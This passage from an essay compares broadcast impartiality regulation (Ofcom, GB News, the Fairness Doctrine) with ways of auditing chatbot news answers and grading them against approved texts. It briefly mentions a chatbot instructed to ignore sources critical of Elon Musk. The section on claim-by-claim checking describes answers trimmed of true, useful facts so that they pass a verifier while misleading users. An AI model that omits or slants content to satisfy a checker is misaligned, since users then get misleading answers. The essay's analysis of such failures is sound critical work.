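Wikipedia's editors rate outlets so that others know which ones to cite. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, instead judges what broadcasters put on air. It keeps no list of sources that a news programme may use, so a journalist can quote a minister, a blogger or Russian state television.

### What "due" impartiality requires

Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. Impartiality means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. A broadcaster therefore doesn't have to give every view equal time or include every argument. The right treatment can also depend on the type of programme, what its audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. The earlier *Broadcasting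 Act 1990* specified that the duty does not demand "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles".

The rules get stricter as the subject gets more political. On matters of political controversy or current public policy, television and national radio must be duly impartial, either within a programme or across a linked series. On major matters, they must also include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give those views due weight, in the same programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. Presenters outside the news may express opinions if the programme or series adequately represents alternative views. Channel owners may not use their channels to air personal views on these subjects. A similar rule for chatbots would come close to banning the instruction, once given to Grok, to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

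Words like "significant" and "appropriate" leave a good deal to Ofcom's judgment, so its decisions are a better guide to the rule than the text alone.

### The prime minister on GB News

On 12 February 2024 GB News, a right-leaning channel, broadcast a live hour in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience. Ofcom's *People's Forum* (2024) records 547 complaints. Ofcom first decided that the government's record was a major matter with a general election approaching, so the stricter rules applied. It then looked for other significant views in the programme. GB News pointed out that it had chosen not to know the audience's questions in advance. Ofcom recognised this, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, but the channel had also decided that the presenter would not challenge Sunak's answers, and it had no other way to include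 alternative views. Finally, Ofcom looked for a linked programme that might restore the balance, but GB News could not identify one that it had agreed to broadcast.

None of this reasoning depended on whether Sunak's answers were true. An hour of entirely accurate answers could have broken the rule.

Ofcom's *Decision* (2024) announced sanctions against GB News that October, including a £100,000 fine. GB News challenged the fine in the High Court and lost on 4 December 2026, more than two years after the election that had made the programme so sensitive. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the broadcaster is considering an appeal.

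CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review* explains that the High Court quashed two earlier Ofcom decisions against GB News, over programmes in which the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg had presented breaking news. But the courts have given little support to another defence broadcasters use, that viewers can hear the other side elsewhere. In a case RT brought, the Court of Appeal found no express requirement for Ofcom to consider unlinked programmes, according to the law firm Wiggin.

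Other critics think Ofcom is too lenient. When an MP raised this with Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, in October 2026, he encouraged two prominent critics "to set up a left-wing version of GB News". Barnett (2026) argues in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that the regulator misunderstands the law. Barnett seems right on this point, because the Code requires balance within each service, while Cheshire's suggestion would set one slanted channel against another. AI developers face the same choice between offering a country several chatbots that are each balanced and offering it a conservative one and a progressive one, and people who use only one chatbot would notice the difference.

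### Complaints to the BBC and false balance

Someone who objects to a BBC programme normally has to complain to the BBC first, in stages set out in a guide by Ofcom (2017, last updated November 2026). The BBC replies at stage 1a and looks at the complaint again at stage 1b if the reply doesn't satisfy the complainant. Stage 2 is an appeal to the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit. The complaint can go to Ofcom only after that, unless the BBC misses its own deadlines or the matter is exceptional, such as likely incitement to crime. Ofcom publishes the results of its investigations and can fine the BBC for serious or repeated breaches.

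Ofcom concedes in *A Mystery Shopping Exercise of the BBC First Complaints Process* (2024) that this system gives the BBC "a unique and material advantage over other broadcasters". Many people presumably give up partway through. Since December 2025 Ofcom has had a duty to review a representative sample of stage 2 complaints that nobody referred to it, so it can now see some of the cases in which the BBC's decision was final.

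In August 2017 Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who disputed mainstream climate science. Lawson wrongly claimed that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter did not correct him. The BBC at first defended the interview as part of a range of views, but its complaints unit later upheld complaints about it. In April 2018 Ofcom found that the programme had breached the rule on due accuracy.

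The interview became a standard example of false balance, the presentation of two positions as similarly well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The geneticist Steve Jones had warned the BBC about this in a 2011 review of its science coverage, which found that the BBC gave too much attention to marginal opinions on man-made climate change. In 2018 BBC News told its journalists that impartiality did not require them to include outright deniers of climate change, just as it did not require a guest to dispute a football score.

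The Code had not required the mistake, because "due" weight already allowed an editor to give a fringe view little time or none. But the editor had to know which views the evidence supported, and scientific disputes don't always have an authority that can settle them. In the spring of 2020, an editor who treated the WHO as that authority would have excluded the scientists who thought Covid-19 was airborne. Lawson's objections to the cost of climate policy were a legitimate contribution to a debate about values, even though his claim about temperatures was not.

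### The American Fairness Doctrine

The United States once had a comparable rule, the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949. It required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format. Related rules gave people a right to reply to personal attacks.

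One such attack reached the Supreme Court as *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small station in Pennsylvania had carried a talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis, who attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Court sided with Cook and the FCC. It reasoned that there were far fewer frequencies than people who wanted one, so the government could require licence holders to share theirs.

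Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. The Court reasoned that choosing what to print was the job of editors, and that the threat of a compulsory reply might lead them to avoid controversy. In *Red Lion*, it had called the same worry about broadcasters speculative.

By 1985 the FCC had come to agree that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, and in 1987 it stopped enforcing the rule. Much of its evidence came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone and described stories they had dropped or toned down. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, provided better evidence in a 1976 book. He described how Democrats in the 1960s had organised complaints to make right-wing radio programmes, including Hargis's, too expensive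 for small stations to carry. In 1997 the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk formats had grown sharply on American radio after 1987, especially on AM.

That growth fits the theory, but it may have had other causes. Music was moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and national talk shows had become cheap to distribute. More talk also doesn't necessarily mean more balanced talk. There is good evidence that the doctrine could silence particular programmes, but its effect on the total amount of controversial coverage remains uncertain.

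A chatbot can most easily avoid complaints about slant by refusing political questions, as America.gov did. The fairness doctrine's first duty, to cover controversial issues at all, was supposed to prevent this kind of silence, but the FCC almost never enforced it. A law requiring every American chatbot to present opposing views would probably also conflict with *Tornillo*, since the number of chatbots isn't limited by available frequencies. The federal neutrality rule avoids this problem to the extent that it covers only what the government buys.

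### Broadcasters test AI assistants

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC applied journalists' standards to AI answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each organisation told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect, for example if an error could mislead the reader.

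| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context: could a non-expert understand the issue? | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to its content |
| Any of these | 45% |

Gemini had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Sourcing problems explain most of that gap. Gemini did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotations, with significant errors in 14 percent of its answers, compared with 16 to 20 percent for the others.

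The 271 graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants summarised. Those organisations compete with AI assistants for readers, and they used the results to ask regulators for better treatment. The design limited bias somewhat. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder for graders to favour one company over another, and project teams checked that the evidence supported each significant issue. But the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one organisation to 67 percent at another, which may partly reflect how strict the graders were. The study also had no human baseline. It would have been useful to include some of the broadcasters' own short news summaries, unlabelled, and see how many failed.

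The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no repeat seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o, so they are well out of date.

The closest thing to an update is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with web search in February 2026. The 2,100 multiple-choice questions were drawn from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. The best four models scored between 90 and 96 percent. Scores fell by about 16 points on average when the models had to answer in their own words, and accuracy in Hindi was only 79 percent. When a question contained a subtle false premise, accuracy dropped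 to between 19 and 70 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the broadcasters' because this test measured narrow facts, while the broadcasters' journalists also marked down missing context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes other recent tests in which chatbots got the facts right but were weak on context and judgment.

### Editorial standards as grading criteria

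The broadcasters also published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sets four criteria for answers: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and proper sourcing. It lists 38 ways an answer can fail, most of them with real examples. One is out-of-date information, as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Another is faulty reasoning, as when Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

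Like Ofcom's Code, the toolkit has no list of permitted outlets. It faults sources that are out of date, irrelevant, partisan in the wrong context or without adequate editorial control, so the same article can suit one question and not another. It also counts omitting a significant viewpoint as a failure, much as Ofcom did with GB News. None of the 38 headings covers giving a marginal view too much weight, which is odd given the BBC's experience with climate change. The closest thing is a general requirement to convey how certain a claim is.

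Journalists grading answers by hand sometimes needed hours for a single one, so *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the grading. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals developed the standards, other specialists applied them to sample answers, and the team then adjusted AI judges until their verdicts were similar to the specialists'. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the specialists reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral but only 0.39 on whether a claim was true. They often disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, for example whether "most states" was an exaggeration.

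In May 2026 Wilde and colleagues used the judges to grade four models on 3,135 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best on source quality, but only 59 percent of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.5, which used weaker sources. Some of that difference may come from the judge, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and tended to reject claims that experts accepted. The full rules for judging neutrality are proprietary, so a company that fails can't check the reasoning the way GB News could.

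### What AI companies could borrow

Ofcom's Code covers licensed broadcasters and the BBC, not ChatGPT, but parts of the system would transfer fairly easily to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish standards, which is the simplest part, but no outsider has the power to rule that they have broken them.

Broadcasting rules also make someone responsible for the result. GB News was not excused by the fact that it hadn't known the questions in advance, because it had chosen a format with no way to include other views. An AI company can't predict its users' questions either, but it chooses the instructions, the search system and the filters, and it could name an editor responsible for those choices.

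Corrections might work better for AI than for broadcasters. Under the Code, broadcasters should correct significant mistakes quickly on air, but they can't know whether the people who heard the mistake will hear the correction. A company that stores conversations could find the users who received an answer based on a retracted article and notify them. But it would have to search private conversations, which many users would dislike.

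The rules also keep ministers some distance from individual decisions. Parliament set the impartiality duty, Ofcom applies it, and a court can overrule Ofcom. Ofcom is not fully independent, since the government appoints its chair, but a minister who disliked a programme could not simply rewrite Ofcom's ruling on it in the way the American health secretary rewrote the CDC's page on autism.

Broadcast complaint procedures are hard to apply to chatbots because those procedures rely on a single public record. All 547 people who complained about GB News were complaining about the same hour, which Ofcom could watch. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the next person to ask may get a different answer, so a screenshot proves only what one user saw. There could also be too many complaints for a four-stage procedure to handle. A service that answered ten million news questions a day and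 got 1 percent of them seriously wrong would produce 100,000 potential complaints daily.

Balance over a series of programmes doesn't transfer well to chatbots either. A channel can announce that the leader of the opposition will appear next week, but a chatbot's user may never ask a second question. Each answer would have to be balanced on its own, or a regulator would have to measure balance across a large sample. Ofcom's reviews of BBC complaints are a modest precedent for sampling. For chatbots, a regulator could ask the same questions many times from different accounts, but it would also need anonymised records of real conversations, because users word their questions differently from testers. Appeals would make more sense against a source, an instruction or a recurring error than against a single answer.

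### Prominence for public broadcasters

Public broadcasters want AI assistants to feature their work. The 2025 study urges regulators to consider the "prominence and findability" of trusted public service content, and in July 2026 the EBU called for AI rules that recognise such broadcasters as "anchors of trust". British television offers a precedent, since the law already gives the BBC and other public service channels good positions in programme guides, and the Media Act 2024 extends this to their apps on smart TVs.

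The proposal has become more urgent as news habits change. One in five Britons now uses AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey (Ponsford, 2026). The EBU reports that public broadcasters are the most trusted news source in 30 of 33 European markets. Prominence might help most in languages other than English. Suzgun and colleagues found that models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and that over 70 percent of errors came from failing to find the right source. However, their questions came from BBC articles, so the study treated the BBC as the right source by design.

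The main objection to prominence is that it would turn into an approved list. Viewers can still watch a channel listed fifth on a television menu, but a chatbot merges a few sources into one answer, so an outlet that isn't selected doesn't appear at all. The European media project ChatEurope answers only from vetted news articles. That is reasonable for one product among many, but requiring it of every assistant by law would be close to centralised approval of news.

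Somebody would also have to decide which broadcasters deserve the privilege, and public ownership is a poor test. Russian state broadcasters belonged to the EBU until 2022, and Hungary's public broadcaster was a member while it followed the line of Viktor Orbán's government. A fairer rule would admit any outlet, public or private, that met published standards for independence and corrections, and would let an outside body remove any outlet that a government had captured.

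Prominence would probably also do little for accuracy. In the 2025 study, the broadcasters had opened their websites and told the assistants to prefer their reporting, but 15 percent of the answers that referred to that reporting still misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. Even a trustworthy broadcaster publishes material that doesn't belong in a news answer. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the station's comedy programmes as fact.

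## Checking answers against approved texts

Grading one chatbot answer by hand can take a journalist hours, which is too slow for a service that gives millions of answers a day. An approved list seems to allow a faster method. If an operator treats the listed texts as a canon, the standard for what counts as correct, software can compare each answer with them.

### One answer, claim by claim

To check an answer, the software splits it into claims and looks for the approved passage relevant to each one. It then judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and combines these judgments into a result for the whole answer.

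Suppose a passport office approves a single web page as the source for its chatbot. According to the page, expedited renewal takes up to three weeks and costs an extra $60, and mailing can add up to two weeks each way. Someone who flies in five weeks asks about renewing. The chatbot answers that expedited renewal takes up to three weeks and costs an extra $50, and that some countries turn away visitors whose passports expire within six months.

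| Claim | What the approved page has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited renewal takes up to three weeks | Up to three weeks | Supported |
| It costs an extra $50 | An extra $60 | Contradicted |
| Some countries turn away visitors whose passports expire within six months | Nothing | Silent |

Whether the answer passes depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. The wrong price makes it fail under any sensible rule. Once the developer corrects the price, the answer passes a rule that forbids contradictions but fails one that requires support for every claim, because of the third claim. That claim is true and a traveller would want to know it, but a developer who has to meet the stricter rule will train the chatbot to leave it out.

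The shortened answer now states that expedited renewal takes up to three weeks and costs an extra $60. The page supports both claims, so the answer gets full marks. But a traveller who flies in five weeks will conclude that the passport should arrive in time, when mailing could extend the wait to seven weeks. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, discusses this weakness in systems that verify each statement but not what readers will infer from it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges it as a real limit on those methods. A checker could also verify the implied claim that the passport will arrive in time. But it would first have to predict that this traveller will infer it, which depends on the flight date, and that date is in the question, not the answer.

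The first step, splitting an answer into claims, can be done in different ways. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method split the average biography into 20.2 claims and another split it into 32.9. One false claim would lower the biography's score by about five percentage points under the first method and three under the second. A company that reports "97 percent of claims supported" therefore also needs to publish how it counted the claims.

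### How often cited sources support the claims

Most published tests check answers against the sources the chatbot cited rather than an approved list, but the third step is the same. Wu and others built SourceCheckup, an automated system of this kind for medical answers, and described it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, their study showed that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieve documents. The models in that study are now old, but the problem persists.

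In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. The automated judge marked a claim as unsupported when it was uncertain, so some of the claims it rejected may have been supported. As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

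An approved list would fix only part of this. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten models and examined 761,495 citations. They found that 27.1 percent came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, and that 30.6 percent distorted their source. A good list would exclude such blogs, but it wouldn't stop a model from misreporting a government page. GPT-5 drew more than 40 percent of its citations from official institutions and chose an unsuitable source only 8 percent of the time, yet it distorted the source in 42.3 percent of its citations. Claude Haiku distorted 12.3 percent but used unsuitable sources 30.1 percent of the time.

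Invented web addresses are an easier problem, because a program can compare every address with an approved list and reject any that aren't on it, without a model having to judge anything. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7 percent of the addresses cited by agents that write long research reports are invented, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary models with search.

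Overstatement is much harder to catch, because some passage usually supports the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests for it by running two searches through all the documents a report cites. One collects evidence for a conclusion, and the other collects limits, conditions and counterevidence. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. In one example, a report rated one method of generating images above another. Its source did find that people preferred the first method's pictures, but a table in the same source showed that it did worse than the second on another test.

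The systems in this study are recent, and their results varied widely. The researchers regard conclusions with a score of 3 or worse as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions fell in that range, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage would have approved many of these misleading conclusions.

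### What a clean sample proves

Nobody can check every answer this carefully, so an auditor has to take a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 questions at random from those that users ask and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^2000

This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.0015. At 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, or 150,000 failures in 100 million answers. To lower that limit to 1,000 failures, the auditor would need about 300,000 questions with no bad answers.

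The failures may also all affect the same group of people. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns passports for adopted children, and the chatbot gets every one of them wrong. A sample of 2,000 questions has about a one in seven chance of including none of them.

The 0.15 percent limit holds only if the test questions resemble the users' questions. Companies appear to write their own test banks under China's standard. If users ask about other things or word their questions differently, a perfect score on such a bank puts no limit on the failure rate they experience, however many questions it holds. The limit also doesn't apply when a developer fixes the failures and reruns the same 2,000 questions, because the model has been adjusted to pass them.

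Asking each question once also makes a model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every repeat of every variant right in 85.8 percent of groups.

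The gap might well be smaller for a passport chatbot. The exam's designers, who work at Google, started from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Still, an auditor who asks a question once, in one wording, can't tell whether the next user will get the same answer, and America.gov's users sometimes got different answers.

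### When the judge is wrong

A large sample requires an automated judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1 percent of answers break a rule, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both good and bad answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that break the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
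| Answers that don't | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged answers, about 16 percent, are real violations. An operator that blocked every flagged answer would block about five good answers for each bad one. If it published the flag rate as the violation rate, it would report 5.9 percent instead of the true 1 percent.

Pinterest has this problem with its daily estimates of how often users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one view in a thousand involves a violation, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand will be wrong about half the time it flags something. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the judge mainly to avoid false alarms, and has people check a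 random subsample of its decisions.

A standard formula can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. In the example, (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.01, the correct 1 percent. An auditor who doesn't know these rates can estimate them from human-graded answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

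Those estimates have to be very accurate. If the auditor in the example put the specificity at 96 percent, the formula would give a true rate of 2.1 percent. At 94 percent it would give slightly less than zero, which is impossible. So an error of one percentage point in measuring the judge's specificity is enough to make the correction useless. People also disagree when they grade, as NewsBench's specialists did about whether claims were true.

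Sending the flagged answers to a second judge can help a lot. If that judge is also right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, about 78 percent of the answers that both flag will be real violations. But two language models may well misread the same sentence in the same way, and the more often they do, the less the second judge helps.

Other judges miss most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one, used on chatbots that handle customers' transactions, that caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns. If a judge like this finds no faults, the result is uninformative unless people have measured how much it misses. If an auditor knew that it caught 20 percent of failures, a clean result on 2,000 questions would allow a failure rate of up to about 0.75 percent, five times the earlier limit.

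### Limits that better software does not remove

Even a checker that never misread a passage would depend on the approved texts, and real collections of texts contradict themselves. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with another statement there. Whether a checker passes a claim about one of these facts depends on which of the two statements it finds. A single page can also contradict itself, as the CDC's page on autism does in its heading and key points.

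Rules for behaviour have the same problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests that set two worthwhile aims against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Three AI judges compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published Model Spec. For 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, all five answers failed. The share rose to 5.1 percent among requests where the answers differed most, even though such varied answers should have included an acceptable one. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles in the document that conflict or are ambiguous. The judges agreed only moderately (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), largely because they interpreted the principles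 differently.

Undated or unrecorded revisions cause a different error, in which the checker compares an answer with an outdated text. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after February 2026. In August, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It said he was and cited an article on PayPal's own website, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. If the approved list had included PayPal's website, a check that the cited source supported the answer would have passed it.

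One fix is to give the checker a record of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every citation of a replaced document, but so would a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half of the entries. Of the 24 citations whose entries were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when given only the texts, but just one when also given the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. The judges had apparently relied on the record over the documents. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force.

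The canon may contain nothing about a medicine that has just gone on sale or a court's recent change to a rule. The operator has to decide how the checker should treat claims the canon doesn't cover. If the checker rejects them, the chatbot will refuse to answer or give an outdated answer. If it passes them, the chatbot can state anything the canon doesn't mention, including fabrications. Marking them "not covered" is more accurate, but someone still has to look outside the canon to find out whether they are true.

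### Conformity and truth

The most serious limit is that agreement with a canon measures conformity rather than truth. In April 2020, a perfect checker that used the WHO's advice as its canon would have failed a chatbot for saying that Covid-19 could spread through the air. Suppose 2 percent of the statements in a canon are false and the test covers every statement. A chatbot that always tells the truth will score 98 percent, while one that repeats the canon, including its errors, will score 100.

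A test that uses the approved texts as its answer key can't reveal errors in those texts. Paired-prompt tests need no answer key, but they don't check whether answers are true either.

Conformity is still worth measuring where the canon is much more accurate than the chatbot. An error rate of 2 percent is small compared with the 30 percent of citations that Seo and colleagues found to be distorted, so a chatbot that moved closer to such a canon would usually become more accurate. For a passport fee, conformity and accuracy are the same unless the official text is out of date. But it is a mistake for an operator to report conformity as accuracy on questions of evidence, or to treat it as correctness on questions of value.

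An auditor can learn something about the truth from cases where the chatbot contradicts the canon. In each case, one of them is wrong or the question has no settled answer. Specialists who may consult any source could review a sample of these cases. This would have been a good way to catch the WHO's error early. It would not catch errors that the chatbot and the canon share, so the specialists should also check some of the answers that passed.

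### Auditing the process

An auditor can also examine how texts get onto the list, how they change and how outsiders can challenge them. This doesn't require an answer key because the auditor isn't grading answers.

Checking answers against approved texts starts with source records. A useful record lists every approved text with its version, the date, who approved it and why. It should also list texts the operator considered and rejected, because testing answers can't show what the approved list left out. Under China's standard, companies give their source records to an assessor, whereas Wikipedia editors debate sources in public.

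Change logs show whether a text has changed since it was approved. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared American health datasets with archived copies. The Journalist's Resource reports that they examined more than 200 datasets and found nearly half altered, mostly by replacing the word "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets carried a note about the change. Freilich and Kesselheim describe one case in which the official change log was still empty on 1 May. If a survey asked about gender, the new label misdescribes the answers, but a chatbot that quoted it would pass any check against the current official text.

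The two researchers could detect the changes only because someone else had kept the old versions. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a log that the owner of the text maintains. The operator of a chatbot can save a dated copy of each approved text and compare it with the live version every day. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an edit was an improvement. A person can then review the edits that matter.

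Appeals are harder to audit, because few complaints may mean that a source is good, users don't know they can complain, or they have given up. Ofcom has used mystery shoppers to test the BBC's complaints process, and an auditor could do something similar by reporting a known error in an approved text and timing the correction. It also matters whether the person who approved the text decides the appeal, and whether a successful appeal changes the chatbot's answers as well as the list.

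A process audit can also miss problems. In the spring of 2020 it would probably have found little wrong at the WHO, whose mistake about airborne spread seems to have been honest, although the slow response to the scientists who objected would have been easier to detect. An audit would have worked better on the CDC's page. A checker that used the new page as its approved text would have started marking down accurate answers about vaccines, while an auditor who asked who had approved the change, and on what new research, would have had grounds to suspend the page that day.

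## How reliance on shared sources can preserve errors

Entrenchment occurs when an error lasts because the people or systems that could correct it rely on the source that contains it. An auditor can suspend a bad page only after somebody notices the error, and that can take a long time if everyone who might notice gets their information from that page.

### Mill's argument and the reply from expertise

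John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against letting an authority decide what others may hear. Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility", because officials who suppress an opinion they are sure is false assume they can't be wrong. He added that a false opinion may contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear a true opinion challenged tend to forget the reasons for it.

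Mill anticipated the objection that governments have to act on opinions that might be wrong. He accepted acting on an opinion that had survived every opportunity to refute it, and objected only to assuming its truth in order to prevent its refutation. By that standard, a developer who limits a passport chatbot to official pages does nothing wrong, since critics can still publish elsewhere. A state that made every chatbot follow the same pages would come much closer to what Mill opposed.

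The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended some control over what people hear. In a 1991 article on what he called epistemic paternalism, he noted that courts keep certain evidence from juries because jurors might give it too much weight. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he asked how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree. Laypeople often can't judge the arguments themselves, but they can look at credentials, conflicts of interest, track records and how many other experts agree. John Hardwig had argued in 1985 that it can even be irrational for laypeople to insist on thinking such questions through themselves.

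Goldman argued that a claim does not always become more credible when more experts agree with it. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word.

### What a majority is worth

Suppose a chatbot checks five sources on a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority. If each source is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

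10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five sources are right. For p = 0.8 they are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to about 94 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

| Sources | Each one right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 80% | 94% |
| Five copies of one source | 80% | 80% |
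| Five independent sources | 60% | 68% |
| Five independent sources | 40% | 32% |
| One approved source | 97% | 97% |

Mill's argument is stronger when the sources are fairly accurate and independent. Nine independent sources that are each right 80 percent of the time would together be right 98 percent of the time, more often than the approved source. Goldman's argument is stronger when the expert is much more accurate than the alternatives, since it would take about 85 independent sources that are each right 60 percent of the time to match one that is right 97 percent of the time. If most sources are wrong, as they may be in a data void, consulting more of them makes the answer worse.

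Real sources are usually somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose five health agencies are each right 80 percent of the time, but share an assumption that makes them all wrong on one question in ten. On the other questions, they err independently. Their majority would be right about 89 percent of the time, and adding more agencies with the same assumption could not raise that above 90 percent. In the spring of 2020, a shared assumption made the WHO and the CDC both wrong about airborne spread of COVID-19.

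Independent sources also make errors easier to spot. If one of five sources, each 80 percent accurate, is wrong, at least one of the other four will contradict it 99.8 percent of the time, while a copy never will. But independent sources also produce many false alarms, because 59 percent of the time when a source is right, at least one of the other four will contradict it.

An operator also has to check the source against other evidence to establish the 97 percent figure in the table. An operator who approves a source and then consults nothing else will not know if its accuracy falls to 80 percent.

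### How many people rely on an error, and for how long

The damage from an error depends on how many people rely on it, how much each wrong answer hurts and how long the error lasts, which the percentages leave out. Suppose users ask a chatbot 100 different questions, each 1,000 times a day. If the chatbot relies on an approved source that gets three of the questions wrong and takes 400 days to correct them, about as long as the WHO took to describe airborne spread plainly, it will give 1.2 million wrong answers. If it relies on competing sources that get six wrong but correct them in 30 days, it will give 180,000.

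The approved source would do better if it made its corrections within 60 days. Centralised approval spreads corrections quickly as well as errors. A single edit to the approved source can fix the answer for every user by the next day, whereas copies of a mistake on the open web may survive for years. Getting the correction made is the difficult part, because somebody needs evidence against the approved text and a way to get it heard.

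### Zollman's researchers

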